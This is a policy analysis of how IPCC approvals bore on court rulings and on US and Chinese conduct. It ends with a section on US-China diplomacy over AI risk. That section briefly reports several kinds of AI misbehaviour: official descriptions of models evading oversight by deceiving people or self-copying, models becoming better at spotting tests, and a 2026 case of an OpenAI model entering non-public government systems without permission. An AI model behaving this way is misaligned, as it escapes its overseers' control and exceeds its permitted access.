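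Another group of duties comes from the Paris Agreement. The treaty mentions both 2°C and 1.5°C, and the judges concluded that 1.5°C had become the primary goal. They relied on decisions that governments adopted in Glasgow and Dubai, treating these as agreements between the parties about what the treaty means. An IPCC approval could not have counted as such an agreement, because the delegates who approve a summary are not interpreting a treaty. Governments that resisted the report at climate conferences therefore had a better legal reason than any they gave at the time.

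IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* goes further and calls the 1.5°C target legally binding, which is a little too simple because no country can meet a global temperature target alone. The opinion has a more practical consequence for national pledges. IISD also reports that the judges treated the content of a pledge as key to assessing whether a country complies with the agreement. At Incheon, Saudi Arabia had wanted the IPCC to leave these pledges out of its report.

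### What governments argued about the science

China and the four governments that refused to welcome the report at Katowice all took part in the ICJ case. Of these five, only Saudi Arabia and China spoke before the law of the sea tribunal. The United States has never joined the convention that the tribunal interprets. Russia and Kuwait have joined it but did not appear at the hearing.

In Hamburg in September 2023, Saudi Arabia was among the participants that did not challenge the IPCC's authority, although its negotiator had called the 1.5°C report "skewed" in 2018. China sent Ma Xinmin, head of the foreign ministry's Department of Treaty and Law, which had also sent someone to Incheon.

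The American position is the best documented. The United States (2024) told the ICJ in a written statement in March 2024 that knowledge of the risks had grown significantly since the late 1980s and that every country had to act to avoid the worst impacts. It said its 2030 target was consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Its doubts were about attribution science, which estimates how much emissions have contributed to particular changes or events, and which it called "still imprecise" in a heading. That imprecision matters for deciding who owes compensation to whom, but has little bearing on how far emissions have to fall.

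The United States argued mainly about law, maintaining that countries' obligations lie primarily in the climate treaties. It said any duties from other sources were "at most, quite general," and that a country would meet them by carrying out the treaties. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and China also gave the climate treaties priority, in different forms. The judges rejected the idea that these treaties take precedence over the rest of international law, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025).

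Large emitters had good reason to contest the law rather than the science. If the climate treaties contain all the relevant duties and let each country set its own pledge, no IPCC finding can prove that a pledge is too weak. Attacking the IPCC would have been much harder, because dozens of other governments were ready to defend it and several of its authors had already been invited to brief the judges.

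In their accounts of the science, neither the ICJ nor the tribunal mentions the American statement of 2018 or the Saudi objection to the paragraph on pledges. The Biden administration, which wrote the American pleading, did not want to revive a Trump-era disclaimer. So no court has yet had to decide how much weight to give a non-endorsement statement.

Such a statement would probably not keep a finding out of evidence, but it could still have some effect, because both international courts relied on the lack of disagreement. If a government had appeared in The Hague and disputed the findings, the judges could not have written that the participants agreed, and would have had to weigh the evidence themselves. They would very likely still have accepted the IPCC's findings, but on the strength of its work alone.

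### How far the rulings reach

The four decisions differ greatly in whom they bind and in what they mean for the United States, China, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait.

| Decision | Whom it binds | Relevance to the five governments |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Supreme Court, 2019 | The Netherlands | None directly |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2024 | Switzerland, though the court can apply the same reading to other members | None directly; Russia left the convention in 2022 |
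| Law of the sea tribunal, 2024 | Nobody | Interprets a treaty that all of them except the United States have joined |
| International Court of Justice, 2025 | Nobody | Describes customary law, which applies to all five, and treaties that apply to their members |

The two opinions that matter most to Washington and Beijing are therefore the two that nobody can enforce. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises American lawmakers, says that ICJ advisory opinions are not binding, but that they may be persuasive and are evidence of what international law is. Bookman (2025), in an analysis from Harvard Law School, writes that the climate opinion could guide later cases in national and international courts. She also concludes that leaving the Paris Agreement does not end US responsibility for climate harm, because some of the duties exist outside the treaty.

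Governments evidently think the opinion matters, since they have argued over how to receive it. According to Arab News (2026), a General Assembly resolution in 2026 welcomed it "as an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and called on states to comply with their obligations. The United Nations record *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* lists Saudi Arabia and Kuwait among seven countries that proposed an amendment to the draft.

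In all four cases the duty came from a treaty or customary law, and the IPCC's findings helped the judges decide what that duty required. Approving a finding therefore has legal effect only where the finding can help interpret an existing duty. Even then the effect is modest. Approval made the reports look more reliable to the judges in Strasbourg and Hamburg, but none of the courts treated it as a government's consent to be bound by a finding.

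But the duty doesn't have to mention the subject of the finding. The human rights convention doesn't mention the climate, and the Dutch judges relied on earlier European rulings about a gas explosion at a landfill, a mudslide and the release of water from a reservoir. In each case the authorities had known of the danger. A court could use a finding about a new danger to apply an old duty in the same way, if the government has accepted the duty and the court has the power to hear the case.

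## What approval has meant in practice for Washington and Beijing

The courts used IPCC findings to decide what an existing duty required. US law has contained a similar duty for decades. Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit a pollutant from new motor vehicles if the agency's head judges that the pollutant contributes to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. A scientific judgment can therefore start regulation, as happened in 2009, when IPCC reports were among the main evidence.

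American delegates had helped to approve those reports. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025), the United States first missed an IPCC session in February 2025, in Hangzhou, China. It was therefore present for all six assessments, from 1990 to 2023, and for the three special reports of 2018 and 2019. These approvals took place under three Republican and three Democratic presidents.

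At least one new American president has questioned a summary approved under his predecessor. Governments approved the first part of the IPCC's third assessment in Shanghai in January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton presidency. In March, George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emissions targets for developed countries. In May, his White House asked the National Academy of Sciences which parts of climate science were most and least certain, and whether the IPCC's summaries differed in substance from its reports. Line-by-line approval is supposed to ensure that they don't, and American delegates had taken part in it four months earlier. The academy largely agreed with the IPCC, though it thought the summary emphasized uncertainty less than the chapters did.

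### The 2009 endangerment finding

In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. EPA then had to decide, on scientific grounds, whether these gases endangered people. The Bush administration was approving the IPCC's fourth assessment that same year, but doing so did not make it more willing to regulate. In December, EPA officials emailed a draft endangerment finding to the White House, where staff left the email unopened. EPA issued the finding two years later, under President Obama.

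The agency relied mainly on assessments from the IPCC, the US Global Change Research Program and the National Research Council. In the technical document behind the finding, it explained that these were recent and drew on a large body of peer-reviewed work. It also gave a political reason for relying on them, that US government agencies had commissioned them, written them, or reviewed and formally accepted them. A footnote cited a federal research program's view that governments acknowledge the legitimacy of the science when they approve an IPCC summary. At Incheon nine years later, the United States argued for a much narrower reading of what approval means.

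So approval mattered somewhat in Washington, although the government was citing its own approval to support something it wanted to do. EPA would probably have reached the same conclusion without the IPCC, since two American sources also supported it. Opponents argued in court that the agency had handed its judgment over to outside bodies. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2012 because an agency may rely on existing research. The court's reasoning did not depend on whether the government had approved that research.

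The finding led to greenhouse gas standards for cars from model year 2012 onward. The Clean Air Act provided for this follow-up, which the IPCC's own rules do not.

### Repeal and withdrawal

The first Trump administration weakened the vehicle standards but kept the endangerment finding. The second rescinded it on February 12, 2026, in what EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls "the single largest deregulatory action in U.S. history." According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the rule appeared in the Federal Register on February 18 and repealed the standards for past and future model years. As Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* points out, it did not repeal the limits on power plants and other stationary sources, though it removed much of their legal basis.

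EPA's official reason was that the Clean Air Act does not authorize it to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. Its 2025 proposal had also attacked the science, but it based the final rule on a new reading of section 202, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset* (2026). If EPA had argued that greenhouse gases were harmless, its opponents could have quoted summaries that American delegations had approved under Bush, Obama, Biden and Trump, but those summaries were irrelevant to the legal argument.

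The approved science may have helped push EPA toward the legal argument, but the agency had another good reason to prefer it. If the courts accept that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover climate change, a later administration would need a new law to restore the standards, and couldn't do it by pointing to new evidence.

Undoing the finding took a published proposal, a round of public comment and a final rule with reasons that opponents could challenge in court, while leaving the IPCC took only a memorandum. President Trump signed it on January 7, 2026, and the Federal Register printed it as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It gives one reason for leaving all 66 listed bodies, that staying in them would be "contrary to the interests of the United States." It lists the IPCC among the non-UN organizations, although two UN bodies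 founded the panel.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the memorandum, adds security, prosperity and sovereignty as reasons. JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes the administration's complaint that many of the bodies promote "radical climate policies." These are objections to what the organizations do. The administration did not dispute any IPCC finding in the memorandum, and it did not have to retract any approval to leave.

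Past approval did not prevent the United States from withdrawing, or even make withdrawal awkward. The IPCC's rules have no procedure for taking an approval back, so the United States remains one of the governments that approved the earlier summaries. The withdrawal matters more for future summaries. If no American delegation attends the approval sessions, nobody will be able to say that Washington agreed, so it will not need a disclaimer.

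Individual Americans still hold senior posts at the IPCC. Kate Calvin, a former NASA chief scientist, co-chairs the working group on mitigation and answered governments' questions in Bangkok in March 2026. Ko Barrett became the IPCC's interim secretary later that year.

### What China wants the reports to cover

China had contested several passages at Incheon, but it filed no statement there and was not among the four governments that refused to welcome the report at Katowice. It may already have won enough changes to find the text acceptable, though it has not said so publicly. It may instead have preferred to let Saudi Arabia take the criticism.

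China's conduct at Hangzhou in 2025 is better documented. Governments were agreeing on outlines for the three main reports of the seventh assessment, and China objected to much of the outline for the mitigation report. Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that China wanted the IPCC to leave assessments of current policies, climate pledges (NDCs) and long-term targets to the political level. New Zealand said that evaluating policies and legal frameworks is within the remit of science. China argued that science is value neutral and that evaluating an individual country's policies is not science because it involves value judgments.

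China's argument had some merit for evaluations that depend on values, such as whether a carbon tax is fair. But it would also have excluded empirical questions, such as whether the tax reduced emissions or whether a set of pledges adds up to a given temperature.

China got part of what it wanted. China, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Nigeria opposed a reference to "NDCs, long term targets, and other national policies," while Vanuatu, Belize, Switzerland and the United Kingdom wanted to keep it. The final wording mentions emissions pathways "considering current policies and projections," but not the pledges (NDCs). China also suggested deleting an item on emissions from existing and planned long-lived infrastructure, which would include coal plants. Switzerland and Norway tried to save a shorter version, but the working group dropped the item.

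An outline doesn't fully bind the authors. Switzerland and Ireland reminded delegates that its entries were only indicative, and an author who assesses "current policies and projections" will find it hard to ignore what governments have promised. But at Incheon, Saudi Arabia argued that the authors had no mandate to discuss NDCs because governments had left them out of the outline. China helped bring about the new outline's omission of pledges, and any government that dislikes a paragraph on them in the next mitigation report can make the same argument.

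Besides deletions, China asked for a chapter on international cooperation, more on technology transfer to developing countries, and a reference to historical responsibility for emissions. These additions would have made the report more useful to China in negotiations, while the deletions would have made it less useful to others.

### The 2060 pledge

On September 22, 2020, Xi Jinping told the UN General Assembly that China's CO2 emissions would peak before 2030 and that the country would become carbon neutral before 2060. This was a large change of policy, and it came two years after China had helped approve the 1.5°C report. If approval changed what Beijing did, this would be the most likely case.

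The evidence for that is circumstantial. Xi referred to the Paris Agreement in his speech but not to the IPCC. Three weeks later, researchers at Tsinghua University presented a large study of China's long-term options, with pathways for both 2°C and 1.5°C. The study had begun in 2019 and was led by an institute under Xie Zhenhua, who had been China's chief climate negotiator for years. People close to the decision therefore had worked-out scenarios for 1.5°C, which they had commissioned soon after the IPCC's report appeared.

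That makes it likely that 1.5°C science helped to frame the choice, but it is much weaker evidence that approval mattered, because Chinese modelers could have read the report whether or not a Chinese delegation had agreed to its summary. The leadership also had other reasons to act, including pressure from the European Union and the prospect of dominating the markets for solar panels and batteries. The date it chose, 2060, is ten years later than the one the 2018 summary gives for the world as a whole, so China could not have taken it straight from the summary. China could defend the later date on grounds of equity, since developed countries started emitting earlier.

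### The timetable of the next assessment

Since January 2024, governments have been unable to agree on when to publish the three working group reports of the IPCC's seventh assessment. Carbon Brief's *IPCC: Governments split on 'accelerated' climate reports* quotes a participant at the first meeting where they disagreed, in Istanbul, who said that most of the resistance to finishing in 2028 came from Saudi Arabia, China and India. The UNFCCC's second global stocktake ends that year, at COP33 in November.

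China has been less outspoken than the other two since then. Carbon Brief's account of the dispute in April 2026 named India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia as the most vocal supporters of a later date. But Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, still counted China among the countries resisting the 2028 schedule in December.

At the Bangkok session in March 2026, China joined India, Saudi Arabia and several others in asking for the schedule, which was not on the provisional agenda, to be added. Templeton and Wilkins (2026), in *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, report that China then told the meeting that IPCC reports serve policymakers at many levels and that the stocktake is not their only important use. China backed Singapore's suggestion to collect written views and prepare options for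 the next session. It also supported a draft decision to set up a task group, but many European and Latin American countries rejected the draft. When the chair, Jim Skea, offered a version without the task group, more than a dozen countries opposed that too, though China is not listed among them. Skea closed the item without a decision.

The countries that want more time have some real arguments. Kenya's representative to the IPCC, Patricia Nying'uro, has said that researchers in developing countries need longer to carry out and publish studies that the reports can cite. India pointed out in Bangkok that even if the current reports were ready in 2027, the next set could not be ready for the third stocktake in 2033. The underlying problem is that assessments take about seven years and stocktakes come every five. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports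 that the IPCC noticed this mismatch in 2017 and considered shortening or lengthening its cycle, but could not agree on either.

The complaint that the 2028 schedule is rushed is weaker. If the mitigation report came out in September 2028, all three reports would be finished five years and two months after the cycle began. By Carbon Brief's dates, that is about as long as the fourth assessment took and ten months less than the fifth. The schedule therefore has a precedent, though Luxembourg was wrong to suggest that it compares well with the fifth assessment.

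By October 2026, governments in Addis Ababa had narrowed the choice to four options, which Bomzan lists.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The physical science report would be ready before COP33 under every option. The dispute is mostly about the other two reports, especially the one on mitigation, which compares what countries are doing with what a temperature limit requires. In Hangzhou, China tried to remove climate pledges from the mitigation report.

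China has usually given other reasons for wanting a later date. Basu reports that the countries in this camp cite scientific rigor, gaps in the research, the burden of reviewing drafts and the need for wider participation. China has enough scientists and officials to review drafts, so the last two reasons apply much more to Kenya, though China can still raise them on behalf of other countries. In a Climate Home News story republished by PINA, a Pacific news association, three delegates said China's public statements did not match its positions in closed meetings. They thought China and some other relatively rich developing countries feared the findings would increase pressure on them to cut emissions.

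The delegates were anonymous and may have been on the other side of the argument. But in Hangzhou, China's climate envoy, Liu Zhenmin, praised the use of IPCC findings in the first stocktake the same week that the Chinese delegation was trying to narrow the scope of the next mitigation report. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was "clearly" obstruction by some countries, though she also considered some of the concerns about inclusivity legitimate. China's position, too, seems to have combined obstruction with some legitimate concerns.

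The delay may already mean that the reports will miss the stocktake. Skea had warned that they could appear in time only if governments agreed on a schedule by the end of 2026. According to Carbon Brief, when governments approved the 2027 budget on December 4, they put off the schedule to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions. Governments that wanted a later date may get one without winning a vote or persuading the others.

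### How far the contrast holds

The United States has tended to limit the effect of approval after a summary is approved, while China has tended to do so beforehand. The table shows how the four questions about political commitment apply to each country.

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Can it later deny the finding without a visible reversal? | Yes. It disclaimed endorsement in 2018, and it repealed the endangerment finding without disputing IPCC findings | It has had little need to, since it tries to settle the wording beforehand |
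| Can others cite the approval against it? | Island states tried in 2018 and met the disclaimer | Yes, and it filed no reservation in 2018, but it may have softened the passages that matter most |
| Does approval start a follow-up process? | The Clean Air Act provided one from 2009 to 2026 | The global stocktake could, which gives China a reason to resist the 2028 schedule |
| Does policy change? | Vehicle standards, until a later president repealed them | The 2060 pledge, though its link to approval is unproven |

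The United States bargains too, as it did at Incheon over equity and fisheries. In the working group sessions of 2021 and 2022, under President Biden, American delegates intervened about three times as often as Chinese ones. China may have intervened less partly because India and Saudi Arabia were making similar points, but these figures give no reason to think bargaining is distinctively Chinese. Unlike China, the United States has sometimes found bargaining insufficient and also disowned the result.

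Elections also do not explain every American retreat. The Bush administration approved the fourth assessment and ignored EPA's draft finding within the same year. The first Trump administration wrote the 2018 disclaimer but left the endangerment finding in place. Retreats can also be reversed, as the Biden administration's statement to the International Court of Justice showed.

China is less obstructive than the countries it is grouped with would suggest. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia and India wanted an open-ended review of the IPCC's rules, including a requirement of consensus for all decisions. China sided with Sweden and Austria, which saw no need for major changes. In Lima, the Dutch scientist Bart van den Hurk and Xiaoye Zhang, a Chinese scientist who co-chairs the physical science group, presented the compromise schedule, which would have had all three reports finished by September 2028.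 Zhang was acting for the IPCC, not Beijing, but the Chinese government had nominated him as co-chair.

Their latest climate pledges show the contrast more clearly than their conduct in meetings. In March 2023 both governments approved a summary stating that global greenhouse gas emissions would need to fall 60 percent from 2019 levels by 2035 to keep warming within 1.5°C. In December 2024 the Biden administration pledged to cut American emissions by 61 to 66 percent from 2005 levels by 2035. A month later President Trump ordered the country out of the Paris Agreement. In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. The figures use different baselines, and a global average does not determine any one country's share. Still, the American pledge was ambitious and lasted about a month, while the Chinese pledge is so modest that a future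 government would have few reasons to abandon it.

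## What Washington and Beijing have signed or declined on AI risk, 2023 to December 2026

Governments have signed declarations on AI at summits, nominated experts for reports that governments cannot edit, and announced agreements after leaders' meetings, but no AI panel holds approval sessions like the IPCC's. Washington and Beijing have each joined some of these efforts and refused others.

The hardest subject for a joint finding would probably be loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The two governments have mostly dealt with it indirectly, through general statements of concern or rules about keeping humans in charge.

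### Declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which concerns "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The signatories wrote that substantial risks may arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent." The second risk is that a system might do something other than what the people running it want. They said these risks arise partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do, and they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm."

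Here both governments made a claim about the world in their own names, which the IPCC never asks of them. The claim is cautious, because "may arise" gives no probability or date, and a government could sign it without believing that any existing system was dangerous. The declaration also had no underlying report, so nobody could check the sentence against a chapter, as the authors did with the IPCC summary at Incheon.

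China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but, unlike the United States, did not sign the ministerial statement. That statement gave the clearest official description of loss of control from this period. It listed among possible severe risks models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

Also in May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI. They issued no joint text and held no second round under President Biden. That year the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions by consensus, one drafted by the United States on safe and trustworthy AI and one drafted by China on help for developing countries. Neither resolution contains a finding on loss of control.

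Biden and Xi Jinping reached a narrower agreement in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily claim that the other misreported it. But it is a rule about conduct, and a leader could accept it either because he distrusts AI or because he would never give up that power. The statement also included no way to check whether either country followed it.

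By the Paris summit of February 2025, Donald Trump had returned to office and the two governments had reversed positions. China joined about 60 other signatories of a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the United States declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation.

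Washington's refusal to sign is weak evidence of what it thought about loss of control, because the declaration barely covered the subject. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but didn't repeat the warning about control. Washington refused because it wanted less regulation. Britain also refused, but because it wanted more substance, including on national security.

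In February 2026 both countries signed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi, which focused on spreading the benefits of AI. Earlier that month both had declined to sign a declaration on military AI that about 35 other governments supported at a conference in A Coruña, Spain.

### Reports written by experts

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which people often compare to an IPCC assessment. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and independent experts write it and decide what goes in it. For the first full edition, about 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but no government approves the text line by line, and the report does not claim to represent the views of the governments that support it.

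The report therefore shows whether governments are willing to nominate experts and back a scientific assessment, but not whether they would approve a finding, because nobody asks them to. An American or Chinese nominee who commented on a chapter did not commit Washington or Beijing to its contents.

The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, nine days after Trump's inauguration. Nominees from the United States and China took part. The report described loss of control as a future scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not cause this, but they disagreed widely about how likely it was in the following years. An approval session would probably have spent a long time on that disagreement, but the experts could report it because only they had to settle the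 wording.

The second edition, published in February 2026, reported that models had improved at some of the relevant skills, such as working on their own for longer, and had become better at telling when they were being tested, which makes it harder to predict from tests how they will behave in use. China again backed the report. The United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. It had backed only the first full edition, under an arrangement made by the Biden administration.

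In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and covers only non-military AI. Its mandate, much like the IPCC's, is to produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The first report was due at a UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026.

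The United States had let the resolution pass, but in February 2026 it voted against the list of panel members. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favor, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Like President Trump's order a month earlier to leave the IPCC, this was an objection to the institution, and the panel had not yet published any science. The list included two Americans and two Chinese members, but they do not represent their governments, and governments don't negotiate the panel's reports. Neither the vote nor a report could therefore establish that Washington or Beijing accepts a particular finding.

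### The summits in Beijing and Washington

The two governments have made more progress with each other than through these larger bodies. When Xi met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, he named AI as an area for cooperation, along with others such as money laundering and infectious disease, according to Fortune (2025). Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a reason to hold them even for an administration that doubts AI is dangerous.

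The two governments had already described that summit differently. Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) compared their announcements and found that China had expressed hopes about American tariffs, which the American statements did not mention.

The AI talks began as part of trade negotiations. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in New York just before Xi's state visit in September and called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful," as CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports. China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion as the two countries' first "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism," according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since officials had already met in Geneva in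 2024.

Xi then visited the United States from September 23 to 25. At the end of the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists AI among the eight, along with tariffs, Iran's nuclear program and the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo.

### Two versions of one agreement

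The two governments published separate texts rather than a joint one. The White House issued its version, the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on the evening of September 25. China's cabinet, the State Council, published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news story that ChinaTechNews republished, quotes the AI passages from both. The table compares them. Its last row draws on news reports about the White House's account and on Xinhua's list.

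| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
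| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not among the eight outcomes |

Apart from names and dates, the two passages match almost phrase for phrase, so officials very likely worked from a common draft. The difference between "by" and "in" is small, though a meeting in October would have fit only the American version. Both governments call it the "next" exchange, which suggests they count the New York talks as the first.

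The choice of name could matter more. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. If the White House means only AI in general, the two passages have the same scope. If American officials ever used the word in the researchers' sense, an accident with an ordinary model might not count as an "SI incident," but China could still call it an "AI incident."

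*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) and *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) both report that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. But the Chinese government kept writing "AI" in both English and Chinese. Either Xi agreed to the term in conversation and his officials ignored it, or the White House overstated what he had agreed to.

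At an IPCC session, the delegates would have had to choose one word or delete the sentence. By issuing separate texts, the two governments avoided that argument, and each could announce success at home. But if a dispute arises over which systems the agreement covers, there is no agreed wording to quote.

### What the two leaders think of the danger

The passages contain no assessment of how serious the risks are, and the leaders' remarks differ. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a Manila Times story, reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control. At the White House in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

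The two leaders' positions are weak evidence that Xi believes in the danger and Trump doesn't. Xi gives up little by calling for human control, since it fits a state that already supervises its AI companies closely, and it makes China look responsible beside the United States. Trump agreed to an incident channel, which would be pointless if nothing serious could go wrong, but it could still be useful to someone who worries only about cyberattacks or about one country mistaking an accident for an attack.

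China also wanted to avoid seeming to accept the American approach. On September 28 a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, whether China was changing its position. The reporter noted that China had favored broad multilateral rules and had recently founded an international organization for AI cooperation, but that the new arrangement looked more like the American idea of narrow safety talks. Guo didn't answer directly. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), he repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. So in public Beijing treats the dialogue as an addition to the UN process, which Washington rejects.

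### What was planned for November

The best source on what China wanted from the next round is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television. It cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The article names three of these problems.

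The first was a common way to classify and grade risks. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as a "major risk" and which kinds of model behavior amount to severe loss of control. The article argues that they can't coordinate later unless they agree on these definitions. The second was the incident channel. Officials would have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what happens if a government fails to report one. The third was to give China a full part in discussions on AI and to let more countries be heard.

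Bessent gave the American version in a speech in New York on November 10, saying that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), ChinaTechNews' copy of a Straits Times report, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology." He also said the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

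Both agendas include incidents and human control, but one would commit the two sides to more than the other. Exchanging best practices requires no agreement on whether the danger is real. Defining severe loss of control would come closer to such agreement, since officials would have to describe the behavior they have in mind, perhaps with examples. They could still agree on a definition without making any finding about how likely such a loss of control is.

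A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

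The same article mentions an incident that shows why the criteria matter. In June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service without permission. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, and the incident apparently did little damage. China would have good reason to want to hear about such a case, but the United States might not want to report it. The two governments have published nothing that settles whether it would have to.

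### Shenzhen and the missing round

Relations were tense in the days before the leaders met. The United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked on November 16 whether the agreement would affect the summit, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The same day, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in data centers abroad.

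Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account, republished by Guangming Online as Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control." Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence," according to the same account, which quotes neither leader on an AI agreement. Trump also said at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

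Bessent described something more definite when he got home. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not act on its own in "major military actions." The first phrase covers every military use, including a drone choosing its route, while the second would let the technology act on its own in smaller operations. Later in the interview, Bessent spoke only of major operations.

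If the leaders did agree on this, the agreement went well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments published the Lima rule in 2024, and this time the Chinese account does not mention military AI. Xi's remark about human control is broader than Bessent's claim, and the account presents it as a request by Xi, with no sign that Trump agreed.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The Chinese account doesn't mention it, and BigGo, a financial news aggregator, is a weak source for such a large claim. The phrase may refer to the military rule, since Bessent also spoke of safeguards besides human involvement. BigGo also reports that Trump said he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence but didn't go into exactly what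 it means. That would leave the question of the September texts unchanged.

There is no public record of a separate session of the dialogue in November. On October 8, Mao referred a reporter's question about the date and the level of the officials to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). No date had been announced by November 17. On November 24, after the summit, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as planned for that month. In the commentary, Gilad Abiri treats the agreement to talk about risks as settled and proposes that the two countries move on to what developers must do before they release a system.

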